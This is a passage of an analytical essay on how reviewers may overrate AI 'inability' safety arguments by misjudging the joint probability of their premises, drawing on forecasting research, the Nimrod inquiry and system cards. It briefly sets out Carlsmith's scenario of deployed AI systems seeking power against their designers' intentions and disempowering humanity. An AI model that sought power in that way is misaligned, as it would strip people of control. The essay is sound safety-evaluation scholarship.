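Their procedure has five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, meaning a group of similar past cases, estimates the average outcome in that class and how widely the outcomes vary, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates predict outcomes in this field, and moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average, further if the outcomes are hard to predict. For example, an editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of similar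 books should not predict that its sales will be in the top 5%, because sales depend on much besides the editor's impression. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. Wiese and colleagues cite later tests on large construction projects that support reference class forecasting, a method based on the procedure.

Remembering past experience is not enough to correct optimistic predictions. For the computer exercise, Buehler and colleagues asked one group of students to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished. These students were still a day too optimistic on average. Another group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that could happen. Their average prediction was 7.0 days, the same as their average completion time, and 60% finished by the date they had predicted, compared with 29%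 of students who got no such prompt. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, but the average bias disappeared because pessimistic errors now balanced optimistic ones.

Past experience can also mislead forecasters. These students finished the exercise much earlier than they said they usually finished assignments, so predictions based strictly on their past would have been far too pessimistic. Wiese and colleagues add that the outside view works best where comparable projects are easy to identify, and they consider such cases relatively rare.

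### What differs in a safety argument

The planning fallacy applies directly to one part of the cyber case, the seven-day shutdown that Barrett and colleagues analysed, because it is a plan with a schedule. The developer could time drills and earlier updates to build a record of how long they take.

Most premises of an inability argument are about facts at the time of the assessment, not about how quickly somebody will work. For example, the test tasks either stood in for the real harm or did not, even if nobody knows which. A student who falls behind can work late and still meet the deadline, but an assessor cannot make a false premise true by working harder. The premise that the finding holds for the whole deployment is closer to a forecast, because it depends on what users do with the system later.

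The most important difference between project plans and inability arguments is feedback. When a project misses its deadline, the planner learns that something in the plan failed. If capability elicitation was inadequate, the developer may never find out, because no user draws out the missing capability or because someone does so without telling the developer. Planners stay optimistic despite regular and obvious failures, and assessors of inability arguments may see hardly any failures to learn from.

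### A record of inability claims

The natural reference class for an inability argument is earlier claims that a model lacked a capability. A claim should count as overturned if later work on the same model, perhaps with better prompts or tools, showed that it had the capability. A newer model that has the capability does not refute a claim about the older one. If the claim covered the whole deployment, it should also count as overturned when users unlocked the capability after release.

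An assessor could compare a new inability claim with the same developer's earlier claims, all developers' claims about the same capability, or every inability claim. Kahneman and Tversky describe a similar choice for a publisher predicting a new book's sales, who could look at books by the same author, on the same topic or of the same type. A broader class has more members and so gives a steadier average, but its cases are less similar to the new one and may have little in common with each other.

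They also suggested comparing projects that seem too different by the percentage each went over budget. That percentage reflects how realistic the planners were, even though development costs in two technologies may have nothing in common. Similarly, a test for cyberattack skills and a test for help with biological weapons measure different things, but an assessor can compare how often later testing overturned the developers' conclusions in each area.

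Such a record would be harder to interpret than a list of completion dates. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers have made 40 inability claims, and that other teams have thoroughly re-tested ten of them and overturned three. The error rate would be at least 7.5% (3 in 40) if the other 30 claims were all correct, and at most 82.5% if they were all wrong. The rate among the re-tested claims is 30%, but teams may have re-tested the models that looked most suspicious. Re-testing a random sample of models would narrow the range.

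The record of past claims may also become outdated quickly. Early claims about weak models were easy to get right because those models were far below the dangerous level. Claims about models close to that level are more likely to be wrong, so a record of mostly easy cases would make the next claim look safer than it is. Recording how far each model fell below that level would let assessors compare a new claim with past claims about models at a similar distance from it.

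An assessor with a usable record of past claims could adapt Kahneman and Tversky's last step. Suppose 70% of comparable claims survived thorough re-testing, and the assessor's reading of the new case suggests a probability of 0.90. If assessors' impressions of earlier claims did not predict which ones survived, the estimate should be 0.70. The better those impressions predicted survival, the closer the estimate can stay to 0.90.

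A record of how often similar claims held up would include failures caused by assumptions that nobody wrote down, which multiplying the probabilities of the listed premises leaves out. But it measures how often the conclusion was true, which is normally more often than all the premises were true. If an assessor multiplies the probabilities of five premises to get 0.62 and then finds that 80% of similar claims held up, the two figures can both be right.

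## When a joint estimate above the product is not an error

Fischhoff's spinners were physically independent, so an estimate above the product of their probabilities was too high. The premises of an inability argument are rarely independent, because the same people usually do the work behind most of them. If those people do it well, all the premises probably hold, and if they are careless, several may fail together. The true joint probability can therefore be well above the product of the separate probabilities, and an assessor's estimate above that product may be correct.

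### What the five premises allow

In the five-premise example, the separate probabilities allow any joint probability from 0.55 to 0.85, not only the product of 0.62. An assessor could reach 0.80 without any contradiction by believing the following:

| Premise | Probability on its own | Probability if all the premises above it hold |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers the routes to harm | 0.90 | 0.90 |
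| The test tasks stand in for the real harm | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Capability elicitation was adequate | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| The evaluators measured the results correctly | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The finding holds for the whole deployment | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Product | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The two columns are consistent if mistakes tend to occur together. For example, the test tasks could be sound 97% of the time when the threat model is good, 27% when it is bad, and 90% overall. The joint probability can also be below 0.62. If the budget is fixed, the hours the team spends on capability elicitation may come at the expense of the test tasks, so that success on one premise makes failure on the other more likely.

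The five premises' probabilities of being false add up to 0.45, so an argument like this has 0.45 false premises on average, however the failures are distributed. A joint estimate of 0.80 means that 20% of such arguments fail. Those 20% contain all the false premises, so each failed argument has 2.25 on average. The average would be about 1.2 if the premises were independent, and 3 if the joint probability were 0.85. A reviewer can ask whether it is plausible that failed arguments of this kind have more than two false premises on average.

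### Testing an assessor's estimate

A reviewer who has the assessor's joint estimate can compare it with three other figures:

- **The lowest premise probability.** A joint estimate above this, such as 0.90 in the example, is always wrong, however the premises are related.
- **The product of the assessor's own successive conditional probabilities.** A joint estimate above this product is incoherent. If the assessor in the table said 0.84, that would be below the weakest premise but would contradict the 0.80 in the right-hand column.
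- **The product of the unconditional probabilities.** A joint estimate above this one proves nothing by itself. The reviewer has to find out whether the assessor thinks the premises are linked, and why.

If the assessor's answers are incoherent, the joint estimate may be too high or the conditional probabilities may be too low, and you can't tell which from the comparison. An estimate that passes the comparison may still come from bad reasoning, since someone who anchored on a typical premise and never thought about how the premises are related could also say 0.80.

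### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also give an answer that is too low. Someone might split a claim into many stages, give each a moderate probability without assuming that the earlier stages succeeded, and multiply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. According to the Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy*, it can make almost anything look improbable, including things that happen.

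Its main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he argued that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%, and Silver's published figure was 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied 25% for the two remaining stages.

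Arbital suggests that Silver judged the later stages by picturing Trump as he was in August, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already beaten his rivals in the early contests. The last stage was also unnecessary, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the party convention.

Small changes to each stage's probability make a large difference to the product. In a May 2016 article quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low for Trump's chance of winning the nomination, but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Six equal stages give 12.5% if each has a probability of 71%. Silver's own estimates had risen into that range before any state voted. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes them as 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and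 12 to 13% in early January. At least four stages still remained in January, and four stages at 50% would give only 6%.

This case is weaker evidence than it appears. The market price in March reflected everything traders had learned about the race by then, so it is not exactly the conditional probability Silver should have given in August. A single nomination also cannot prove that 2% was wrong, and Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable at the time. Silver put most of the blame on not having used a statistical model. Sam Wang, in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, pointed to forecasters' commitment to "The Party Decides", the theory that party insiders largely determine the nominee. If Wang is right, Silver may already have been sceptical of Trump and used the six stages only to put numbers on that scepticism.

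### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example in AI safety is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

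| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
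| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system built out of scientific curiosity. In a May 2022 note, he put his overall estimate above 10%.

He discussed the multiple-stage problem himself. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, so they treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. As a partial remedy, he added versions of the argument with fewer premises, and versions about things going well rather than badly, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across them. But he warned that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can make it hard to see how many things have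 to be true. So a possible bias in multiplying does not show that another method is better.

Carlsmith's total is sensitive to how well he imagined the earlier premises being true when he estimated each later one. Suppose imagining them more fully had raised his probabilities for the second to fifth premises to 94%, 47%, 77% and 47%, with the first unchanged because it depends on nothing before it. The product would then have been about 10%, twice his figure. This is only an illustration, since his note does not explain the revision. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the number much too low.

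Carlsmith's premises lead to a catastrophe, while those of an inability argument lead to the conclusion that a system is safe. A product that is too low therefore understates the danger in his case, but in an inability argument it makes a safe system look less safe than it is. For a reviewer worried about releasing a dangerous model, the multiple-stage fallacy is less harmful than overestimating the joint probability, although it could delay or block the release of a useful model.

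### Do people condition too little?

Yudkowsky's explanation assumes that people adjust less when they imagine an event than when they learn that it happened. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested this with 60 students and the 1992 US presidential election. One group learned from a website whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a swing state, then estimated the chance of the same result in a second state. Another group only supposed the result in the first state, and a control group heard nothing about it.

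The students who learned the result gave an average estimate of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for those who supposed it and 0.51 for the control group. The two states actually went the same way in 60% of the pairs. Supposing the first result barely changed the second estimate, although the students who learned it clearly thought it relevant.

Two earlier experiments in the same paper are less clear. Students judged cards that each showed a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. Some saw one half of a card and estimated what was on the other half, while others made the same estimate after only supposing what the first half showed. Those who supposed were less accurate, with average errors of 0.16 against 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.21 against 0.13 in the second. But supposing didn't make people consistently too cautious, since their answers were further from 0.5 than the other group's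 in the first experiment and closer to it in the second.

People may generally draw weaker conclusions from evidence they imagine than from evidence they see. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, tested this online. A computer picked one of two bags of coloured balls, drew a ball from it, and asked participants how likely it was that the ball came from each bag. Participants who had to suppose the ball's colour were over 50% further from the correct answer than those who saw it, and they more often gave the evidence too little weight. A third group considered both colours on the same screen, which removed the extra error only when the two colours were equally informative. Aina and colleagues deliberately left out weak evidence, which people in other studies had overrated, so their result may not apply to premises that are only loosely linked.

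Overall, the experiments support the claim that people condition too little, at least when one event is a fairly strong sign of another. None asked people to suppose four things at once, as an assessor must when judging the fifth premise of the example.

In the election experiment, supposing that something was true moved the estimate only about 15% as far as learning it did. Assume the conditional probabilities in the five-premise table are correct, but the assessor moves only 15% of the way to them from the unconditional ones. The assessor's conditional probabilities then multiply to 0.65, but the correct joint probability is 0.80. If the same assessor judges the whole argument directly and says 0.80, that answer is correct even though it is incoherent with the product. A reviewer who always trusted the product would replace 0.80 with 0.65.

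### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky had used an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, of the chance that cryonics (freezing bodies after death) would lead to revival, as an example of the fallacy. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that his probabilities were conditional. He gave little weight to the possibility that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He agreed that it is really hard to imagine several surprising steps as if one had seen them happen, and thought people should therefore take such predictions less seriously.

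Kaufman still preferred the method to guessing at something large and uncertain as a whole, because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy. His evidence was the conversion funnel, the series of steps from a first contact to, say, a purchase. In his experience, estimating the rate for each step and multiplying works much better than guessing the overall rate. This evidence is less applicable to a safety argument, because a business can measure how many customers who reached one step went on to the next, while an assessor has to estimate the conditional probabilities without such data.

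The online forum discussion *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* includes a warning about splitting a claim too finely. Suppose the right probability of a claim is 0.9, and an assessor divides it into 24 parts, treats them as independent, and gives each 0.95. The product is 0.29. To get back to 0.9, each part would need about 0.996, which most people would hesitate to write down. But one commenter jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that multiplying conditional probabilities is invalid. The commenter thinks people go wrong by conditioning badly or by treating optional stages as necessary.

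An inability argument needs all five premises to establish its conclusion, but the system can be harmless even if a premise is false. An assessor who multiplies the premises' probabilities and reports the product as the probability that the system is harmless makes the mistake that the commenter describes.

The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse error, which critics can make when they list ways an argument could fail. Suppose a critic lists 20 independent ways for an inability argument to fail and gives each a 2% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is then 33%. If the right figure for each is 0.5%, the chance is under 10%. People find it hard to tell 2% from 0.5%, so a long list of remote possibilities can make a sound argument look weak, just as a long list of premises can.

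## How the bias could enter the assessment of an inability argument

One team drafts an inability argument, colleagues review it, someone summarizes it, an outside reviewer may examine it, and an executive or regulator decides whether to act on it. In the five-premise example, the premises have probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.62, the probability that all five hold if they are independent. Everyone involved could overestimate the probability that all five hold, though for different reasons.

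### Drafting

The drafting team will probably open with its best evidence, such as a test on which the model scored far below the danger threshold. A reader who anchors on that result will overrate the whole argument. It is hard to say how much the opening matters, because a reader who averages while reading would give more weight to whatever comes last.

The team's purpose is a more serious problem. Nancy Leveson, who has published several critiques of safety cases, argues that they suffer from confirmation bias, which means looking for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlooking evidence against it. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), people often attribute this to starting from a presumption that the system is safe enough. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) dismiss some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises but find this one credible. Hobbs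 (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the developer aims to show that the system is safe, not to find out impartially whether it is. They suggest that in a cyber safety case, this could lead a developer to choose proxy tasks that are less likely to bring out the dangerous capability.

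Confirmation bias in rating the premises adds to any error in combining them. If it has raised each of the five ratings by 0.05, their product should have been 0.47, and an assessor who gives the whole argument a probability of 0.80 is 0.33 too high.

### Accepting premises one at a time

Next, the developer's internal reviewers go through the premises and mark each one "accepted" if its probability is at least 0.90. The premise about capability elicitation is at 0.85, so the team spends another two weeks on elicitation and raises the probability to 0.90. The reviewers then accept every premise and report that the argument meets the 90% standard.

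The bias does not enter this assessment. The premises now have probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.66 if the premises are independent. If they are not, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90.

Philosophers know this problem as the lottery paradox. Imagine a lottery with ten tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.90 chance of losing, so a person who accepts any claim with a probability of 0.90 should accept that ticket one will lose, that ticket two will lose, and so on for all ten. Together, these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false. Their chances of being false add up to exactly one, and the probability that all ten are true is zero.

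The preface paradox is closer to the position of someone writing a safety case. A careful author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains some mistakes. Both attitudes are reasonable. If a book makes 100 independent claims and each has a 0.99 chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 63%. Likewise, a reviewer could have good grounds for accepting each premise of a long safety case and for believing that at least one of them is false. Accepting every premise therefore does not justify the same confidence in the conclusion.

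To guarantee a probability of at least 0.90 that five premises all hold, however they are related, their probabilities of being false can total no more than 0.10, or 0.02 each. The threshold for each premise would then have to be 0.98. With fifty premises, it would be 0.998.

#### Doubts that disappear on the form

Reviewing premises in order helps because a reviewer who has accepted the threat model will naturally judge the test tasks as if it were sound, which gives the conditional probability needed to calculate the joint probability. The reviewer goes wrong by forgetting that they accepted the threat model at 0.90, not 1.

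For the assessor who thought the premises were linked, the conditional probabilities multiplied to 0.80. But a reviewer who has recorded the first four premises as ticks considers only the doubt about the last one, the 0.015 chance that the finding will not hold for the whole deployment. The argument then looks about 98% secure. Each of the reviewer's judgements was sound, but the form led them to leave out the doubts about the first four premises.

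The bias enters more easily when different specialists review different premises. A security expert may approve the test tasks, a machine-learning engineer the capability elicitation, and a statistician the measurement. Each can be right about one premise without anyone having formed a view on all five. The person who then reviews the whole argument sees five approvals from people who know more about the individual premises.

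Some published methods also decide on acceptance before assigning probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) apply probabilities only to safety cases already judged sound, and mainly to less critical systems or to the doubts that remain. For the most critical systems, then, the main judgement is a yes or no. This is defensible if reviewers accept a premise only when the remaining doubt is tiny, because the doubts then stay small even when added up, but it is much less defensible if they accept premises at a probability of 0.90.

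### Verdicts without numbers

After the internal review, somebody writes a summary for people who will not read the argument. Recent system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, contain such summaries. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) summarises several findings under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds for dangerous models. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern producing known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones.

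According to MCNAIR's outside review of the same finding for another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic ran several tests of Mythos 5.1, some automated and some with people using the model, and concluded that it could not replace that expertise.

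The finding is an inability claim, and it needs roughly the same five premises as the invented example. The right-hand column is a reconstruction and not Anthropic's own list:

| Premise | What the novel-weapons finding requires |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Replacing rare experts is the main way a model could help a well-resourced team |
| Test tasks | The tasks, such as designing RNA sequences, stand in for that expertise |
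| Capability elicitation | The people and programs running the tests got the model's best performance |
| Measurement | The scores are right, including those that depend on human judgement |
| Deployment | No later tool or technique will supply what the model lacked in the tests |

According to MCNAIR's review, the finding depends heavily on human-intensive evaluations. These are probably closer to the real danger than an automated quiz, which strengthens the second premise. But they also rely on the participants' skill and effort, which may weaken the third and fourth premises.

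The summary verdicts are in words and give no joint probability that a reader could compare with the premises. Alignment risk for Opus 5, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, is "very low". In Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), the model's help to would-be weapon makers is "limited", with some stated uncertainty. "Does not cross the threshold" could mean that Anthropic puts the chance that the model is below the threshold at 0.99 or at 0.70. A cautious developer might assign a model to the higher category on slight evidence, and "not CB-2" would then be a strong statement. The words alone don't show whether that is the case here.

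A verdict in words also makes a bad estimate harder to check. If an assessor puts the probability that every premise holds at 0.90 when one premise is at 0.85, anyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see it if the assessor says only "very unlikely to give meaningful help". Readers then have to supply their own number, and they may choose one that fits the strongest evidence they remember.

#### Claims that rest on earlier claims

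Several of these findings depend partly on a comparison with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. According to its card, Sonnet 5 does not cross the threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That inference works only if Mythos 5 was also below the threshold.

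An argument that compares a new model with an earlier one adds two premises. The earlier finding must have been right, and the new model must be no more capable at the dangerous task. If the first premise has a probability of 0.90 and the second has 0.95 given the first, the comparison gives the new finding a probability of 0.855. The second premise's probability may be near one when one model is plainly weaker than another, as with Sonnet 5. It should be lower when the claim is that a model is "not more capable overall", as Anthropic wrote of Opus 5 in comparison with Claude Fable 5, because a model can be weaker on average and stronger at one dangerous task.

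A reader who sees that the previous model passed may overlook the earlier doubts and treat the result as settled, just as the internal reviewer treated the threat model as settled. If the first finding was wrong, every later finding that relies on it loses its support, so five reassuring findings in a row may provide little more evidence than one.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover more than inability. In one of them, the chapter on novel weapons has separate headings for the threat model, for the models' use, capabilities and behaviour, and for risk mitigations, followed by an overall assessment of risk. This order is sensible, but it leaves combining the parts until the end, and the overall assessment shares a single page with four other headings.

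### Starting from the developer's figure

Suppose the summary of the five-premise argument gives a probability of 90%, and an outside reviewer reads it before making an estimate. Without seeing that figure, the reviewer would have reached 66%. If the reviewer instead starts at 90% and moves halfway to 66%, the estimate ends up at 78%.

Some of the reviewer's movement towards the developer's figure may be reasonable. The developer has read logs that the reviewer has not, and may know that the same well-run team did all the work, so that the premises tend to be true or false together. The developer's figure can therefore contain information that a random number from a wheel of fortune does not. But if the 90% is only the threshold that each premise had to meet, the reviewer has moved towards a figure that does not estimate the probability that every premise holds.

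In the best-documented failure of a safety case, the people checking it seem to have simply accepted its conclusion. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel met a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review*, an independent report led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave and published by the UK government in 2009, examined the safety case that should have identified the danger. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

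BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard was among them. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The Ministry of Defence team then classed the fire hazard as "tolerable".

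The argument that every hazard was under control failed because 40% of the hazards were open. A reviewer could have found this by counting them, without any probability theory. So the Nimrod case is poor evidence that reviewers combine probabilities badly. It is better evidence that reviewers can rely on a summary instead of checking the premises, and that an independent reviewer can sign off without making their own judgement. It is also only one case, which the inquiry studied because an aircraft was lost.

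Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A system can be safe even if its safety argument fails, but the Nimrod's record was poor evidence that it was. The manufacturer had added a hot-air pack in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling in about 1989, and the RAF was flying an ageing fleet harder than before. An AI developer who assumes a new model is safe because earlier models did no harm is relying on similarly poor evidence if the new model has new tools.

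#### Audits and diagrams

Auditors can also overlook the substance of a safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that audits tended to look at the process behind it instead. He found the same problem in Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A reviewer who confirms only that each premise has a supporting document, an author and a date has likewise checked the process and not the substance.

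At sign-off, an executive may see only a diagram. Barrett and colleagues advocate showing executives confidence visually where possible, since many have a limited technical background. But Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly that complex coloured diagrams of an argument can dazzle people and make both their makers and viewers overconfident. A diagram can follow both pieces of advice if it shows the joint probability of the premises. A tree of green boxes, each above 0.90, could lead an executive to assume that the whole argument is as probable as each premise.

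### Calculations that make the same mistake

One remedy is to have software, rather than people, combine the probabilities of the premises. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published ways of doing this for NASA. They tried to reproduce each worked example, then changed it slightly to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve, and in six of these, good evidence for one claim could hide missing or contrary evidence about the same claim or another.

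Their clearest example concerns a system with 21 hazards, all of which must be under control. The technique, by Ayoub and colleagues, takes a score for how well the evidence supports each claim and calculates a score for the main safety claim. Graydon and Holloway cut the support for the evidence on one hazard from 0.80 to 0.05:

| Version of the argument | Calculated support for "all hazards dealt with" |
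|---|---|
| Evidence intact for every hazard | 0.80 |
| Evidence for one hazard undermined | 0.77 |
| The same, but 19 of the other hazards counted as one | 0.08 |

The undermined hazard barely affects the result when there are many others, but it determines the result once 19 of those others are merged, although nothing about the system has changed. If the scores were probabilities, the joint probability could not exceed 0.05 in either version. Good evidence about the other hazards does not strengthen the case on the undermined one, just as four strong premises do not make a weak fifth more probable.

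Two of the twelve techniques explicitly use weighted averages. If an assessor intuitively averaged the premises' probabilities and then checked the result with one of these techniques, the two would agree, but the agreement would not be evidence that the result is right. Graydon and Holloway also worried that people might trust a calculated figure more than it deserves because it looks precise.

Another of their examples concerns a premise like "the threat model covers the routes to harm". They took a published calculation in which an analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. Raising that to 99.9% gave 90.0% confidence that the system was safe, and lowering it to 0.1% still gave 86.4%. They found it implausible that someone who completely distrusted the hazard analysis would be 86% sure the system was safe. A person could be that sure for other reasons, but not because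 of this argument.

In a third case, a technique assigns confidence to a hazard log based on four questions, including whether a different person checked the log and whether training records exist. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers whom everyone knows to be incompetent, working independently and with complete paperwork. An assessor could confidently answer yes to all four questions, and the technique would then assign the log very high confidence.

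Multiplying probabilities and adding up doubts avoid the first problem, since neither can give a figure above the probability of the weakest premise. But their total falls as the argument gets longer, which is the opposite problem and one that Barrett and colleagues found in their seven-component calculation. All these methods still take somebody's judgements as inputs. Graydon and Holloway concluded that researchers had not shown any of the twelve methods to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

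### An experiment on judging conclusions

Unlike the experiments on spinners and marbles, a study by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski involved arguments. In *Support for argument structures review and assessment* (2011), they say a structured argument is meant to move our reliance on expert judgement to questions where we can trust it. To calibrate and test their own technique, they had 31 master's students assess steps in arguments. Graydon and Holloway report that the students were split into three groups of about ten, each assessing a different type of step. The students were given ratings of the premises on a five-point scale of phrases such as "with very high confidence", and rated the conclusion. Later they rated some of the same conclusions again.

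When students repeated a judgement, their two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories, depending on the type of step. Their answers differed from the technique's results by about as much, 0.66 to 1.10 categories. So a student given the same premises twice might rate the conclusion very well supported one time and one category lower the other. If professional reviewers are as inconsistent, a single verdict on a conjunction depends a good deal on chance.

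The study cannot show whether the students rated conclusions too high. Cyra and Górski compared the students' ratings with the technique's results, but they had used the students' answers to set the technique's conversion between phrases and numbers, so any shared tendency to overrate could have become part of the standard. Graydon and Holloway raised the same concern in general terms, noting that people might assess the sample arguments incorrectly. A test of conjunctive overestimation would need premises with numerical probabilities, a stated relationship between the premises and a correct answer worked out beforehand.

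Hobbs also ran an experiment on whether the notation used to write a safety case influences its structure, which is more relevant to drafting a case than to judging one. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, observe that many methods for assessing confidence exist but that little is known about how practitioners use them. It is easier to survey professionals' opinions than to measure their errors. In a survey that Graydon and Holloway describe, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one method for assessing confidence would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, but none of the 21 had data on whether it did.

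### A checklist of biases

Unusually, Barrett and colleagues list psychological errors specifically for the assessment of an AI inability argument. Their checklist, written for the cyber case, contains questions that a developer should ask about its own argument. Six of these come under "Cognitive Biases": confirmation bias, overconfidence, anchoring, the availability heuristic (relying on whatever comes to mind easily), deference to authority and groupthink. The planning fallacy appears under "Fallacious Reasoning", with logical errors such as circularity.

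The list has no entry for overestimating the probability that every premise holds, though two entries come close. The anchoring question is whether early assessments have had too much influence on later ones, and its example is about judging whether a test method is reliable enough. The planning-fallacy question is whether the developer has allowed enough time and money to fill the remaining gaps in the safety case. That concerns the schedule for the work, whereas the related danger for an inability argument is too much confidence that all its parts are sound.

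Every example under the cognitive biases ends with a change to one part of the argument. A developer swaps a hard proxy task for an easier one, adds a neglected threat, or loses some confidence in a capability elicitation method. In the groupthink example, a challenger points out how little evidence there is on novel attacks, and the developer becomes much less confident about "the corresponding part of the tree". Someone could work through all six questions, correct every premise and still give the whole argument a probability of 0.80 when the product of the premises' probabilities is 0.62.

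Barrett and colleagues also recommend calculating the total, and a developer who does that has less need of a warning. But a checklist is easier to adopt than a calculation. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no standard guidelines on how developers of advanced AI should assess confidence, and they recommend that someone write some. Other industries have more guidance. For example, the standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) has a chapter on avoiding bias.

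#### Challengers

Barrett and colleagues' main defence against bias is to give someone the opposite goal. Developers argue for safety as strongly as they can, and challengers, first inside the organisation and then outside it, look for flaws. They compare this to defence and prosecution lawyers, whose biases roughly cancel. They cite a missile defence system that outside reviewers found could launch by accident. Someone involved said the reviewers found this partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

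Using challengers should work well against errors that come from wanting a particular answer. It is less suited to errors in combining probabilities, which Fischhoff's subjects made about spinners they had no stake in. Challengers normally attack one premise at a time. The developer answers the objection, the premise is marked "accepted" again, and the two sides may never discuss the probability that all the premises hold. A challenger who does dispute the whole argument is likely to present a long list of ways it could fail, and such lists can make a sound argument look weak.

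### How far the laboratory results carry over

Reviewers of AI systems differ from students judging marbles in ways that point in both directions.

Expert reviewers know more about computer security, but that is different from knowing about probability. Physicians committed the conjunction fallacy even when judging patients in their own field. Training in statistics helped people mainly when they could compare a conjunction directly with one of its parts. A reviewer can make that comparison when the five probabilities are on one page, but not when given 200 pages and a summary.

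Reviewers also have days or weeks instead of a minute, and they can use a calculator. But they may not use the time well. QinetiQ's adviser had time to read the reports and didn't. Reviewers at both regulators and developers may spend nearly all their time on the individual premises, which interest them more and are where their expertise lies, and little on how likely the premises are to all be true.

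Accuracy bonuses and real bets did not remove the error in laboratory experiments. In a review, the incentives are larger and differ between the parties. A developer's staff may want the release to go ahead, which would push their estimates up, while a regulator who expects to be blamed for a disaster may lean toward lower estimates. An outside reviewer could therefore offset a developer's optimism even if neither combined the premises correctly.

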